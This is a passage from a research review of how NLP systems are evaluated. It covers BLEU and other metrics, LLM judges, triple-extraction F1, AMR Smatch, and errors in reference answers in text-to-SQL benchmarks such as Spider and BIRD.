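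METEOR and chrF++ correlated significantly with fluency and grammaticality, but not with either measure of accuracy. BLEU also correlated more strongly with ratings of language than with ratings of content, as Reiter and Belz found for weather forecasts. BERTScore ranked the six systems in exactly the same order as BLEU, although it compares vectors and might therefore reflect meaning better.

The table shows the average ratings for omissions and fluency across all six sets of inputs.

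| System | No omissions, people | No omissions, judges | Fluency, people | Fluency, judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral with retrieval | 5.89 | 6.85 | 5.98 | 6.95 |
| Mistral pipeline | 5.58 | 6.57 | 5.78 | 6.87 |
| Rules only | 5.57 | 6.78 | 4.60 | 5.85 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 5.43 | 6.56 | 5.75 | 6.93 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 2 | 4.73 | 6.19 | 5.23 | 6.82 |
| Rules and paraphraser | 4.47 | 5.46 | 5.07 | 6.61 |

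The rules-only program comes from the University of Montréal, whose template system had similar strengths and weaknesses in 2020. Human raters ranked it third for omissions, just behind the second system, and last for fluency by a wide margin. It coped well with counterfactual and fictional inputs, because a template works the same way whatever names fill it. It had more trouble with unfamiliar relations. On the factual inputs, its average fluency score fell from 4.69 on WebNLG to 4.35 on Wikidata.

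People ranked the rules-only program differently for fluency and for omissions, so no single ranking could match both. A score that ranked all six systems exactly as people did for fluency would have a correlation of only 0.66 with their ranking for omissions. Without the rules-only program, people's rankings of the other five systems are identical on all four criteria. The evidence here that the scores follow language better than accuracy therefore depends on one unusual system. This evidence is useful because a program with accurate content and poor prose can show which of the two qualities a score follows, but a competition between five language models of the usual kind would not have revealed the problem.

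The paraphrasing system shows the opposite trade-off. It also starts from hand-written rules, then uses a small T5 model to improve the prose. It was rated about half a point higher than the rules-only program for fluency, but more than a point lower for omissions. The two programs have different rules, so paraphrasing may not explain the whole difference.

Results also changed with the inputs, even though the six systems and the automatic scores were the same. On the WebNLG half, none of the scores correlated significantly with people's rankings. On the Wikidata half, BLEU, METEOR and chrF++ correlated significantly with people's rankings on all four criteria, while BERTScore did so on none.

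The LLM judges ranked the systems well but gave them much higher scores than people did. Their average fluency scores ranged from 5.85 to 6.95, compared with 4.60 to 5.98 for the human raters. The LLM judges often gave the maximum score of 7, which leaves little room to separate good systems. The fluency gap between the best system and the fine-tuned Llama 2 model was 0.75 in the human ratings but only 0.13 in the LLM ratings. The LLM ratings also left more systems statistically tied.

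The LLM judges also use the rating scale differently. The rules-only program's average fluency rating was 5.37 from o3-mini and 6.44 from Gemini 1.5 Flash. A rating of 6.4 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model gave it and how that model rated other systems. The LLM judges also rated the rules-only program's accuracy more favourably than people did, placing it in the top group for omissions. This may be an advantage of using LLM judges, if people's dislike of the program's prose affected how they rated its content.

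### Rule-based generators written by language models

Two studies from 2025 compare differences in wording with differences in accuracy. In both, a language model writes a rule-based Python generator, which then turns triples into text without using the model again.

Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, built their rule-based system from WebNLG's training texts. They gave Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, a set of triples and the reference, and prompted it to write code that would produce that reference and also work for other names. A program ran the code and accepted it if the output was within a few characters of the reference. Otherwise, the model received the error and tried again. This produced 3,408 rules from the training data, and they added about 110,000 for invented inputs.

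Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, used no reference texts. Several copies of a language model divided the work of a software team. One designed the program, another wrote its functions, and others wrote test inputs, checked the outputs and worked out why tests failed. The best version used GPT-4.1.

Both studies compared the new generator with a prompted Llama model and with BART, an older pretrained model fine-tuned on WebNLG. Language-processing experts then checked samples of the outputs against the triples, covering 75 inputs in the first study and 100 in the second. A major hallucination is a fact the data do not support, and a disfluency is a grammatical error or a hard-to-read passage.

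| Study and system | BLEU | Major hallucinations | Omissions | Disfluencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study: fine-tuned BART | 53.3 | 33% | 19% | 16% |
| First study: rules written by Llama 3 | 42.5 | 13% | 8% | 13% |
| First study: prompted Llama 3 | 38.3 | 7% | 7% | 19% |
| Second study: fine-tuned BART | 43.5 | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| Second study: rules written by GPT-4.1 | 39.3 | 0% | 6% | 19% |
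| Second study: prompted Llama 3.3 | 36.2 | 5% | 6% | 22% |

BART had the highest BLEU in both studies and by far the most hallucinations and omissions. In the first study, BLEU ranked the three systems in exactly the wrong order for both kinds of error, and BART led prompted Llama 3 by 15 points, a much larger gap than those researchers usually hesitate to trust. BLEU was more accurate about fluency, since BART's disfluency rate was slightly lower than prompted Llama's in both studies.

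Both rule-based generators also had a higher BLEU score than the prompted model. In the first study, the same Llama 3 model gained about four BLEU points when its code had to reproduce training references instead of using its own wording. The share of texts with a major hallucination rose from 7% to 13%, although with 75 inputs that is a difference of only about five texts.

Lango and Dušek also report BLEU separately for subject categories absent from the WebNLG training data. On these, BART scored 30.5, the prompted model 33.3 and the GPT-4.1 rules 36.2. BART's overall lead therefore came from familiar categories, where it could reuse wording it had learned. On the new categories, BLEU ranked the three systems in the same order as the human counts of hallucinations, though those counts came from a sample of the whole test set, which included familiar categories.

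Using a different automatic score would not have reliably fixed the problem. METEOR and BLEURT ranked the rule-based generator first in the second study, but they ranked BART first in the earlier one. The human samples are also small, and the research groups did the checks themselves. Finding no hallucinations in 100 texts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. This uncertainty matters little for BART, whose hallucination rates were 33% and 40%.

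Results on OpenDialKG, Lango and Dušek's other dataset, show how strongly BLEU can favour systems that imitate the references. These references are conversation turns, which people wrote to continue a chat rather than to describe a set of triples. Fine-tuned BART scored 93.7 BLEU, against 31.4 for the GPT-4.1 rules and 20.4 for prompted Llama 3.3. However, an LLM judge considered only 50% of BART's texts grammatical, compared with 92% for the rules and 98.5% for Llama. The judge found omissions in 14% of the texts from BART, 2% from the rules and 6% from Llama.

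Llama 3.3 was itself the judge and had also checked the rule-based program's outputs during development, so its verdicts may favour both of BART's rivals. The dataset has no human ratings. But a BLEU of 93.7 means BART reproduced most of the conversation turns nearly word for word, and a system given only the triples could hardly have guessed that wording.

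## Parser outputs marked wrong and re-examined by people

A parser's F1 score counts every difference from the reference as the parser's mistake. An output triple missing from the reference is a false positive, and a reference triple missing from the output is a false negative. These counts don't show whether the parser or the reference was wrong, so some researchers asked people to re-examine the differences. People accepted many output triples that had been counted as errors under F1, but rejected many meaning graphs that had high Smatch scores.

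### Triples that people accepted

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2023), in *Revisiting Relation Extraction in the era of Large Language Models*, studied relation extraction, the branch of semantic parsing that turns text into triples. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-3 with 12 worked examples and did not train it further. They tested it on a dataset that pairs drugs with their side effects in medical reports, and on another of news sentences with five relations, such as Work_For, Live_In and Kill. GPT-3 did badly on a third dataset, from the New York Times, which has 24 relations, too many to describe in the prompt. For that dataset they re-examined the outputs of Flan-T5, a much smaller Google model that they had fine-tuned on the training set.

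Three crowdworkers judged each supposed error. For a false positive, they decided whether the triple could reasonably be derived from the text, and for a false negative, whether the missing triple could be inferred from those the model had returned. The researchers overturned an error only if all three agreed. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among several annotators, was 0.83.

| Data and model | False positives judged correct | False negatives judged not to be errors |
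|---|---|---|
| Drug side effects, GPT-3 | 108 of 209 (51.7%) | 136 of 417 (32.6%) |
| News sentences, GPT-3 | 92 of 183 (50.3%) | 56 of 152 (36.8%) |
| New York Times, fine-tuned Flan-T5 | 36.9% | 23.0% |

One news sentence begins "On Friday, U.S. Ambassador Vernon A. Walters displayed photographs". In the reference, Walters lives in the U.S., while GPT-3 returned a triple in which he works for the U.S. Exact matching counts this as one false positive and one false negative, so precision and recall both fall. But an ambassador works for his country, and nothing in the sentence suggests that he lives there.

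Human reviewers overturned other errors for different reasons. GPT-3 wrote "methotrexate" where the reference had the abbreviation "hdmtx". Its output also placed a nuclear plant in Aiken, and placed Aiken in South Carolina, which together imply the reference triple that puts the plant in South Carolina. In the New York Times data, one reference wrongly lists the preacher Billy Graham as the child of his son Franklin, so Flan-T5 was marked wrong for correctly listing Franklin as the child.

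The annotators saw only the differences between outputs and references, so this correction can raise a score but never lower it. Another New York Times reference states that Lower Manhattan contains New York City. A model that had learned to copy such reversals would get full credit, because its output would match the reference and no annotator would check it.

### An uneven comparison with supervised models

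After the correction, GPT-3 had an F1 of 76.5 on the news sentences and 82.7 on the drug data. REBEL, an earlier model fine-tuned on full training sets, had 75.4 and 82.2. Wadhwa and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 with a dozen examples performs about as well as fully supervised models.

They do not report GPT-3's F1 before the correction, but the published counts allow a rough estimate for the news sentences. If every overturned error became a match, an original F1 of about 58 fits both the corrected precision and recall. The correction would then have moved GPT-3 from about 17 points behind to one point ahead. The same calculation gives no consistent answer for the drug data.

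No one corrected the scores of REBEL and the other earlier systems in this way. The researchers argue that exact matching may suit fine-tuned models, which learn to write answers in a standard form. Their own results weaken this defence, since more than a third of the false positives from the fine-tuned Flan-T5 were also correct. If people overturned REBEL's errors on the news sentences at Flan-T5's rates, and REBEL's precision and recall were equal, its F1 would rise from 75.4 to about 83, well above GPT-3's. Those rates come from different data, so 83 is only an illustration, but it shows that a one-point lead means little when people have rechecked only one side's errors. The study is therefore poor evidence that GPT-3 had caught up, although it is good evidence that exact matching underrated GPT-3.

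In a later test in the same paper, people judged the precision of triples that both kinds of model produced from 200 Reuters headlines published in June 2023, after GPT-3's training. GPT-3's precision was 62.0%, compared with 74.7% for a Flan-T5 that the researchers had fine-tuned with explanations written by GPT-3. On the older news sentences, GPT-3 had scored 78.3% and Flan-T5 81.2%. The researchers could not tell whether GPT-3's precision fell further because the headlines were a different kind of text or because it had seen the older dataset in training.

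### Open extraction with an F1 of zero

In *GENRES*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024) went further and let a model choose its own relation names. They tested three kinds of prompt with a version of GPT-3.5. The closed prompt supplies a pair of entity names and a list of relations to choose from. The semi-open prompt lists the allowed relations and entity types, and the model finds the entity names itself. The open prompt asks for whatever relations the text contains. The table shows the results on NYT10m, another dataset of New York Times text.

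| | Closed | Semi-open | Open | References |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples per input | 1.4 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| F1 (exact matching) | 27.5 | 6.5 | 0.0 | – |
| Triples judged factual | 72.3% | 33.7% | 84.0% | 84.1% |

A model that has never seen the dataset's relation names is unlikely to guess them, so an F1 of 0.0 is almost inevitable with the open prompt. Yet 84% of the model's triples passed a check against the source text, about the same share as for the human-made references.

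The same GPT-3.5 version that had extracted the triples also did that check, so it may have misread a sentence the same way both times. The figure for the references is also ambiguous, since the missing 16% could reflect errors in the references or in the check. Some references are plainly wrong, including one that treats the company Barrick Gold as a person who lived in Toronto.

Jiang and colleagues also ran a human study on 100 samples from a different dataset, Wiki20m. Three computer science graduate students compared pairs of extractions from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2, a smaller model called OpenChat and the references, without knowing which source each came from. They chose the better extraction on five qualities, including factualness. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, and in most cases the order agreed with the automatic one.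 This gives some support to using the automatic checks to rank whole models. It does not confirm the 84%, because the students chose between outputs without counting false triples, and they saw none of the NYT10m data.

### When the vocabulary is part of the task

Defenders of exact matching can reply that a fixed list of relations is part of the task, because someone building a database needs every employment fact under the same name. Wadhwa and colleagues prompted Flan-T5 without fine-tuning it, and it produced more than 120 relation names for a task with five. These included Works_For, WorkedFor, Worked_For and Works_at, none of which a search for Work_For would find.

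Apparent synonyms can also differ in ways that matter. One sentence mentions the ambulance that took Lee Harvey Oswald to hospital after Jack Ruby shot him. The reference triple records that Ruby killed Oswald, while GPT-3's records that Ruby shot him. GPT-3's triple is arguably closer to the sentence, but a list of killers compiled from its output would omit Ruby. True triples can be unwanted for other reasons. Jiang and colleagues concede that open extraction is unfocused and might, for example, add a patient's age to a database meant for medical questions. They propose filtering and tidying the triples afterwards, but that second step needs its own evaluation.

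This reply explains the zero on NYT10m well. A database with those relation names could not have used the open output, although the score doesn't measure how well the model understood the text. The reply explains much less of what Wadhwa and colleagues found. The drug data have only one relation, so no output could use the wrong relation name, yet about half of the false positives were correct. On the news sentences, GPT-3 produced relations outside the list of five for only 18 inputs, but annotators overturned 92 false positives. The relation in the ambassador example, "Work_For", is on the list.

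Imposing a vocabulary can also cause errors. In the GenRES experiment, the share of triples judged factual fell from 84.0% with the open prompt to 33.7% with the semi-open one. Under the closed prompt, the model linked the businessman Peter Munk to Toronto with "place founded", which the text did not support. F1 correctly penalises false triples like this one, even when they use the right vocabulary.

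Truth and conformity are therefore worth measuring separately, as the share of triples that people judge true and the share that use an allowed relation, because a developer would respond differently to each kind of failure. Wadhwa and colleagues report that adding written explanations to the examples in the prompt cut non-conforming outputs on the news sentences from 12.5% to 1.1%, so vocabulary errors may be fairly easy to fix.

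### Softer ways to match triples

Recent studies often replace exact matching with looser criteria. *SCRIBES* (2025) and *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025) use nearly the same two steps. A program first pairs output triples with reference triples to maximize their total character similarity. A language model then classifies each pair by whether its triples mean the same thing. In the second study, the researchers compared the model's classifications with human judgement on 150 randomly chosen pairs.

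The second step matters because similar spelling is a poor guide to meaning. Suppose the reference lists 29000 employees for the company Trane and a parser returns 2900. As strings, the two triples are 98% similar by a common measure based on shared characters. A triple that gives Ireland as Trane's headquarters is only 67% similar to one that gives Ireland as Trane's location. Any cut-off between these values would accept the wrong number of employees and reject the reasonable match between headquarters and location.

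The similarity cut-off for counting a match can also change how systems compare. *LLM-based Zero-shot Triple Extraction for Automated Ontology Generation from Software Engineering Standards* (2025) compares a 7-billion-parameter language model with an older extraction program that returns many more triples. The older program had clearly better recall at low cut-offs, but the gap narrowed at cut-offs above 0.5. The paper describes matches as trustworthy from about 0.6.

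The prompt in *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) lists 96 allowed relations, but the scoring program also accepts a relation name that shares a word of at least four letters with the reference or belongs to the same one of 25 synonym groups. Applied literally, the shared-word rule would accept "place of birth" for "place of death". The researchers built the synonym groups by studying confusions in earlier results, including about 150 errors that they considered recoverable. Rules fitted to one system's errors may accept fewer of the errors another system makes.

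Tests of these tolerant methods can also be too easy to pass. *Improving Automatic Evaluation of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Biomedical Relation Extraction* (2025) checks an LLM judge by comparing its counts of correct relations and of all predicted relations with a person's counts. If the person accepts only the first of two relations and the judge accepts only the second, both count one correct relation out of two, and the test records an exact match.

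Softer matching also can't give credit for a true triple that has no counterpart in the reference. The annotators in the GPT-3 study could accept such triples because they checked the text.

### Meaning graphs that score well and mean something else

*SemBleu* includes an early comparison of graph scores with human preferences. Annotators with several years of AMR experience compared 200 pairs of graphs, which four parsers had produced for 100 sentences. Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority decided which graph was better. Smatch, which computes F1 over the triples that make up a graph, gave the preferred graph the higher score in 76.5% of pairs. SemBleu did so in 81.5%, a difference of ten pairs. The annotators were unanimous on only 71% of pairs.

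Smatch and SemBleu were about equally good at scoring whole parsers. People preferred the four parsers' graphs 30, 33, 63 and 74 times, and Smatch gave them 56, 56, 63 and 67 out of 100. SemBleu separated the first two, but its advantage over Smatch was not significant. More importantly, the annotators judged how well each graph preserved the meaning of the reference graph. They would have marked down a correct graph based on a different reading of the sentence, just as Smatch would, so the experiment could not show where Smatch wrongly penalised such graphs.

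Opitz and Frank took 200 sentences from AMR 3.0, the standard test data, and 200 from the novel *The Little Prince*. Two parsers, one built on the pretrained model T5 and the other on BART, had produced a graph for each sentence. Their annotator judged each graph against the sentence alone. A graph was acceptable if it was valid or departed from the sentence's meaning only in a very minor way. On AMR 3.0, just 62% of each parser's graphs were acceptable. On the novel, 69% of the T5 parser's graphs and 58% of the BART parser's graphs were acceptable.

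The rates for ordinary sentences are probably higher, because the researchers chose sentences on which the two parsers' graphs differed. Smatch was 0.75 to 0.77 on the AMR 3.0 sample, compared with 0.82 to 0.84 for parsers of this type on full test sets. There was only one annotator, though an experienced one. The errors were often serious. In one sentence from the novel, the narrator describes his amazement when an odd little voice woke him. A parser left out the waking, so its graph described only amazement at a voice. That graph still had a Smatch score of 0.88, higher than the usual estimates of agreement between human annotators (0.71 to 0.83).

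Smatch also made the opposite mistake, giving two acceptable graphs a score of only 0.2. Both used the general sense of "look", where the reference used the sense of examining something idly.

When the annotator preferred one of two graphs, Smatch scored that graph higher in 72% of cases on the novel and 70% on AMR 3.0. A crude baseline that compares only the graphs' labels and ignores how they connect did so in 66% and 68%. Smatch was worse at separating acceptable graphs from unacceptable ones. When the researchers ranked the 400 graphs from each source by Smatch score, the median acceptable graph was 42 places above the median unacceptable one on the novel and 35 places above it on AMR 3.0. Perfect separation would have produced a gap of about 233 places.

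Smatch was more reliable when graphs differed greatly in quality. The researchers added graphs for 50 sentences from an older parser that scored more than 20 Smatch points below human agreement, and Smatch ranked all of them correctly.

Smatch's ranking of the two good parsers depended on how it averaged over sentences. The usual version pools the triples of all sentences, and it put BART two points ahead on AMR 3.0. Pooling gives more weight to sentences with many triples. "The bird sings" has three triples, but "Jon Bon Jovi sings" has eight because names produce a lot of them. When Opitz and Frank averaged the scores of single sentences instead, both parsers had 0.77. The annotator also preferred each parser equally often, 100 times each with ties split evenly.

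Triple F1 and Smatch tend to err in opposite directions, partly because their units differ in size. A triple in relation extraction is a whole fact, and a short text may have only two or three, so one unexpected relation name can lower the score by a third or a half. A meaning graph breaks a sentence into many small pieces, most of which a good parser gets right, so missing the main event may lower the score by only a few points. Triple F1 is therefore likely to underrate a prompted model that has not learned the references' conventions, while a high Smatch score makes a trained parser look more reliable than it is. Giving partial credit for triples makes F1 more like Smatch, with the same risk of rewarding a false fact because it is close to the correct one.

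### Graphs from current language models

Specialised parsers still lead on Smatch. *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation* (2025) names LeakDistill, which scores 84.6 out of 100 on AMR 3.0, as a state-of-the-art parser. In *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues ran six specialised parsers and found scores from 0.77 to 0.84 out of 1. Two general language models not trained for the task, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-14B, scored 0.12 and 0.09.

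Those two scores are lower than the 0.25 that the graphs of two unrelated sentences can get. The models probably scored this low more because they failed to follow AMR's notation than because they failed to understand English, and Kumar and colleagues point to the difficulty of producing valid graphs. Both models are small by the standards of 2026, and the study included no leading commercial model.

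Models learn the notation when they are fine-tuned. In 2025, Ho fine-tuned four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and reported Smatch scores between 0.779 and 0.804, with Llama 3.2 the best. These scores need some caution because of two discrepancies. Ho gives the size of the test set as 1,722 sentences, but the dataset's own breakdown lists 1,722 for the development set and 1,898 for the test set. Ho also scored six subsets that together make up the test set, and Llama's scores on them ranged from 0.32 to 0.50. The subset scores are averages over graphs of different depths, so they aren't strictly comparable with the overall score. But Llama scored 0.87 on a separate test that also averaged over depths, so the low subset scores remain unexplained.

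*HuAMR* (2025) found that, in Hungarian, a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters had lower Smatch scores than mT5 Large, an older multilingual model, in every comparison that used extra training data.

Neither Ho nor Kumar and colleagues had people check what the graphs mean. Ho computed Smatch and also counted malformed graphs. Llama had the best Smatch score, but Phi-3.5 made the fewest structural errors. In an earlier study described in the 2025 survey, Ettinger and colleagues assessed graphs generated by GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 for format and general meaning, then for the accuracy of arguments and modifiers. But they prompted those models without fine-tuning them, and all three are now old.

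Kumar and colleagues tested whether a parser's uncertainty can warn users of a bad graph. They had each parser produce several candidate graphs per sentence and measured how much the candidates differed. Discarding the sentences whose candidates differed most usually raised the average quality of the rest, but how well this worked depended on which of three scores defined quality. All three compare the graph with a single reference, so a warning that works by their standard may still miss a graph like the one that left out the waking.

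## Audits of text-to-SQL reference answers

Execution accuracy compares the result of a generated query with the result of a reference query written by a person. Because it ignores how the queries are written, database queries look safer to score than triples or meaning graphs. But if the reference query is wrong, a correct answer fails and an answer that repeats the mistake passes.

In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) give an example from Spider-Realistic, a reworded part of the Spider benchmark. A user wants the mobile phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searches for "timmothy" and "ward" in lower case, but the database stores both names with capitals. The query returns an empty table, so a model that finds the number gets no credit. Testing on extra databases doesn't help, because the model's answer is still compared with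 the result of the same faulty query.

### Human verdicts on execution accuracy

Eleven college students annotated Spider, a dataset of 10,181 questions about 200 databases (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018, *Spider*). Pourreza and Rafiei (2023), in *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks*, ran DIN-SQL, which prompts GPT-4, and a smaller fine-tuned T5 model on Spider's 1,034 development questions. Both systems failed the execution check on 102 questions. For each of these, two annotators judged both systems' queries and the reference query without knowing the source of any of them.

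The annotators accepted 81.6% of DIN-SQL's queries, 67.3% of the references and 25.5% of T5's queries. These percentages match 80, 66 and 25 out of 98, so they probably exclude four questions on which the annotators never agreed. The paper's introduction gives 87% for DIN-SQL, which disagrees with its results table.

GPT-4 did better than the reference writers here, but the comparison covered only questions where a wrong reference was especially likely, because two competent systems will usually both fail when the reference is wrong. Nobody made the same comparison on the other 932 questions. Pourreza and Rafiei also did the annotation, and they might have recognised the style of DIN-SQL, which they had built.

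Crediting the accepted queries would raise DIN-SQL's accuracy on the full development set by 7.7 points and T5's by 2.4. Rescoring these questions alone would therefore shift the comparison between the two systems by about five points in DIN-SQL's favour.

In *FLEX*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2024) also checked queries that had passed. They sampled 200 queries that two systems had written for BIRD, a newer benchmark covering 37 professional fields. Half had passed, meaning they returned the same result as the reference, and half had failed. Three SQL experts judged each query and settled their differences by discussion. They rejected 21 of the 100 queries that had passed and accepted 17 of the 100 that had failed. Execution accuracy therefore matched their verdicts on 81% of the sample, with a kappa of 0.62.

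The two kinds of mistake partly cancel out in a total score. At these rates, a system with an execution accuracy of 60% would have 54% of its queries right (0.60 × 0.79 + 0.40 × 0.17), although the check would have misjudged about a fifth of all its queries. The scores could rank systems wrongly if the rates differ between them, as they did for DIN-SQL and T5.

### Errors in BIRD and Spider 2.0

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) audited two benchmarks. BIRD Mini-Dev is an official selection of 500 development questions, two of which turned out to be duplicates. Spider 2.0-Snow has 547 questions about business databases that average more than 800 columns, but its organisers had published reference queries for only 121 of the questions. The table shows how many questions had each type of error, and some had more than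 one.

| Type of error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not fit the question | The question excludes the limits of a range, but the query includes them | 77 | 37 |
| The query misreads the data or tables | An event has several budget entries, but the query does not add them up | 152 | 44 |
| The query or its notes rest on wrong domain knowledge | The query ignores racing drivers who finished a lap behind the leader | 28 | 9 |
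| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |
| Questions with any error | | 263 of 498 (52.8%) | 76 of 121 (62.8%) |

One of the domain errors concerns a question about which state special school has the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. BIRD supplies notes with many of its questions, and the note for this one says that grades 1 through 12 means K-12. The reference query therefore sorts the schools by K-12 enrolment and returns the first. But K stands for kindergarten, so the K-12 column includes children below grade 1. If one school had 300 pupils, 80 of them in kindergarten, and another had 280, 20 of them in kindergarten, the query would return the first school, although the second would have more pupils in grades 1 through 12 (260 against 220).

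This error may not change any system's score. If the same school leads on both counts, a correct query passes anyway. Systems also receive the note, so one that follows it will agree with the reference, while one that relies on its own knowledge of American schools may not. The share of wrong verdicts is therefore probably lower than 52.8%, which is the share of questions with a defect.

Other errors are hard to dispute. One question asks what percentage of the playing cards without a power value are available in French. The database lists 31,053 such cards, and 14,892 of them have a French translation, so the answer is 48%. The reference query counts every translation of every card in the denominator and returns 13%.

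An AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 model found this error. For each question, it ran a series of small test queries on the database and wrote a report on whether the reference was right. It flagged 274 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev and 79 in Spider 2.0-Snow. Two of the researchers then checked each flagged question independently, and all four discussed any disagreement. They confirmed 228 of the flags in BIRD Mini-Dev and 70 in Spider 2.0-Snow. The rest of the errors came from a search for similar mistakes in the same databases and, for BIRD, from an earlier audit by the company Arcwise.

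The researchers judged the agent's flags themselves, which is a weakness because they had an interest in finding errors and read the agent's reasons before deciding. They rejected 17% of its flags on BIRD, however, so they were not simply approving its reports. Arcwise, a separate group, had found errors in only 161 (32.3%) of the same BIRD questions. But the true rate could be higher than 52.8%, because the agent missed 23 of the 161 that Arcwise found, and questions that neither audit had flagged received less scrutiny.

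### Sixteen systems on corrected questions

To measure the effect on rankings, Jin and colleagues drew 100 random questions from the 1,534 in BIRD's full development set and found that 48 needed correction. They changed 41 reference queries, 19 questions and 17 notes, and added rows to some databases so that wrong queries would no longer pass by luck. They then ran all 16 open-source systems from the BIRD leaderboard that they could reproduce.

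The table gives the execution accuracy and rank of half of these systems. In the middle column, people had corrected only the reference queries.

| System | Original | Reference queries corrected | Everything corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73% (1st) | 69% (13th) | 71% (7th) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% (2nd) | 71% (7th) | 69% (11th) |
| GSR | 66% (4th) | 75% (3rd) | 68% (13th) |
| GenaSQL | 64% (6th) | 75% (3rd) | 81% (1st) |
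| CHESS | 62% (7th) | 80% (1st) | 81% (1st) |
| DTS-SQL | 60% (9th) | 58% (15th) | 56% (15th) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% (14th) | 70% (10th) | 75% (5th) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% (15th) | 58% (15th) | 52% (16th) |

After correction, 12 of the 16 systems scored higher, and CHESS rose from seventh place to a tie for first. Spearman's correlation between the original and fully corrected rankings was only 0.32. Before correction, the ranking on the 100 sampled questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the whole development set, so the sample was not unusual.

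Clearer questions and notes could explain part of the change, since they gave the systems better instructions. The middle column avoids this problem because it shows scores with only the reference queries corrected. The correlation between that ranking and the original, calculated from the published scores of all 16 systems, is about 0.4, so wrong queries alone were enough to reorder the systems.

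The individual ranks are much less certain. With 100 questions, a score of 62% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 71%, and the systems originally ranked fifth to sixteenth spanned only nine points. GSR's score rose two points after full correction, but its rank fell nine places. With 16 systems, the correlation of 0.32 is compatible with true values from about −0.2 to 0.7.

Some of these changes may also come from variation between runs. CHESS gained 26 of the corrected questions and lost four, a net gain of 22, but its score rose by only 19 points, so it must have lost a net three uncorrected questions. A rise of 19 points is still hard to attribute to chance, but the exact order of the middle group means little.

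Twelve of CHESS's gains came from questions where only the reference query had changed. In five of these, the original query counted duplicates because the annotators had left out the keyword DISTINCT. SFT CodeS-15B lost credit on two of these five because it had made the same mistake as the annotators, so its wrong answers had been scored as correct.

SFT CodeS-15B and DTS-SQL are both fine-tuned, and fine-tuned models may learn annotators' habits along with the task. Pourreza and Rafiei found that their fine-tuned T5 made several kinds of error in much the same proportions as the references. Kim and colleagues, using a language model as the judge, found that execution accuracy wrongly rejected fewer queries from fine-tuned models than from prompted ones. Fine-tuned BART had a similar advantage under BLEU in data-to-text generation. But correcting the references doesn't always lower a fine-tuned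 model's score. OmniSQL, which is also fine-tuned, gained nine points in the re-run.

### The 153 references from Spider-Realistic

*Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL* (2020) introduced Spider-Realistic, which removes most explicit mentions of column names from Spider questions but keeps the original reference queries, including any mistakes in them. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues reported an audit of these references by two hospital database engineers, each with more than five years of SQL experience. The engineers saw only the question, the database structure and the reference query, and they had to run the query before judging it. They found 51 of 153 references defective.

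The one-third share is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, because the researchers deliberately included the most suspicious questions. Four language models first answered all 508 questions in Spider-Realistic. An AI reviewer then examined every answer that the test suites rejected and flagged 73 questions whose reference answers looked wrong. The engineers judged all 73, plus random samples from the other two groups in the table.

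| Group | Questions in group | Judged | Defective reference | Underspecified question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI reviewer | 73 | 73 | 40 | 15 |
| Some answers rejected, but no flag | 130 | 40 | 8 | 9 |
| No answers rejected | 305 | 40 | 3 | 7 |

To estimate the rate for the whole benchmark, each group has to count according to its size:

(40 + 130 × 8/40 + 305 × 3/40) / 508 = 0.175

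Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the reference answers are defective, with a 95% interval of 12.2% to 22.8%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the largest group, where three defective references are weighted to represent about 23. With the same weighting, about 19% of questions are underspecified. The engineers gave each item a single verdict, so the two percentages can be added to give roughly 37% of questions with a problem. Jin and colleagues' figure of 52.8% for BIRD also includes ambiguous questions, so it is fairer to compare it with this total than with the 17.5%.

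For 94% of the items, the engineers agreed on whether the reference was defective. They worked in the same laboratory as the researchers, and their instructions gave examples of kinds of defect that the AI reviewer had reported. The project lead settled 13 disagreements. These arrangements could have raised the number of defects counted, but many of the defects are clear as soon as someone runs the query. One question asks which car model saves the most gasoline. The database stores miles per gallon as text, so the reference sorts the values alphabetically and returns a Citroën. Sorting them as numbers returns a Mazda.

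Two other experts judged answers from two of the models without seeing the references. They called 17.7% of one model's answers that had passed the full test suites wrong, and 15.1% of the other's. Of the answers that had failed, they called only about 37% and 36% wrong, respectively. This does not contradict Zhong and colleagues, who checked only whether passing queries were equivalent to the reference, because the reference itself can give the wrong answer.

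The test suites, which are the stricter check, agreed with the experts on 77% and 74% of the answers, compared with 79% and 80% for execution on the original database. Testing on more databases reveals more differences from the reference answers, including some where the model was right.

These mistakes affect claims about reliability as well as rankings. Liu and colleagues studied two systems that decline to answer when unsure, with a threshold chosen so that at most 10% of all questions should receive a wrong answer. Both systems stayed just under 10% when scored by execution on the original database, but the experts found that they gave wrong answers to 20.0% and 17.2% of questions.

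### Questions with no single right query

Organisers can replace a defective reference with a correct one, but no single reference is enough for an ambiguous question. Pourreza and Rafiei give the example of a request for the names of car makers with more than three models. The database has one column for short names, such as "Ford", and another for full names, such as "Ford Motor Company". The reference query uses the short names, and the model's query uses the full names. A human evaluator accepted both, but only the short names count as correct under execution accuracy.

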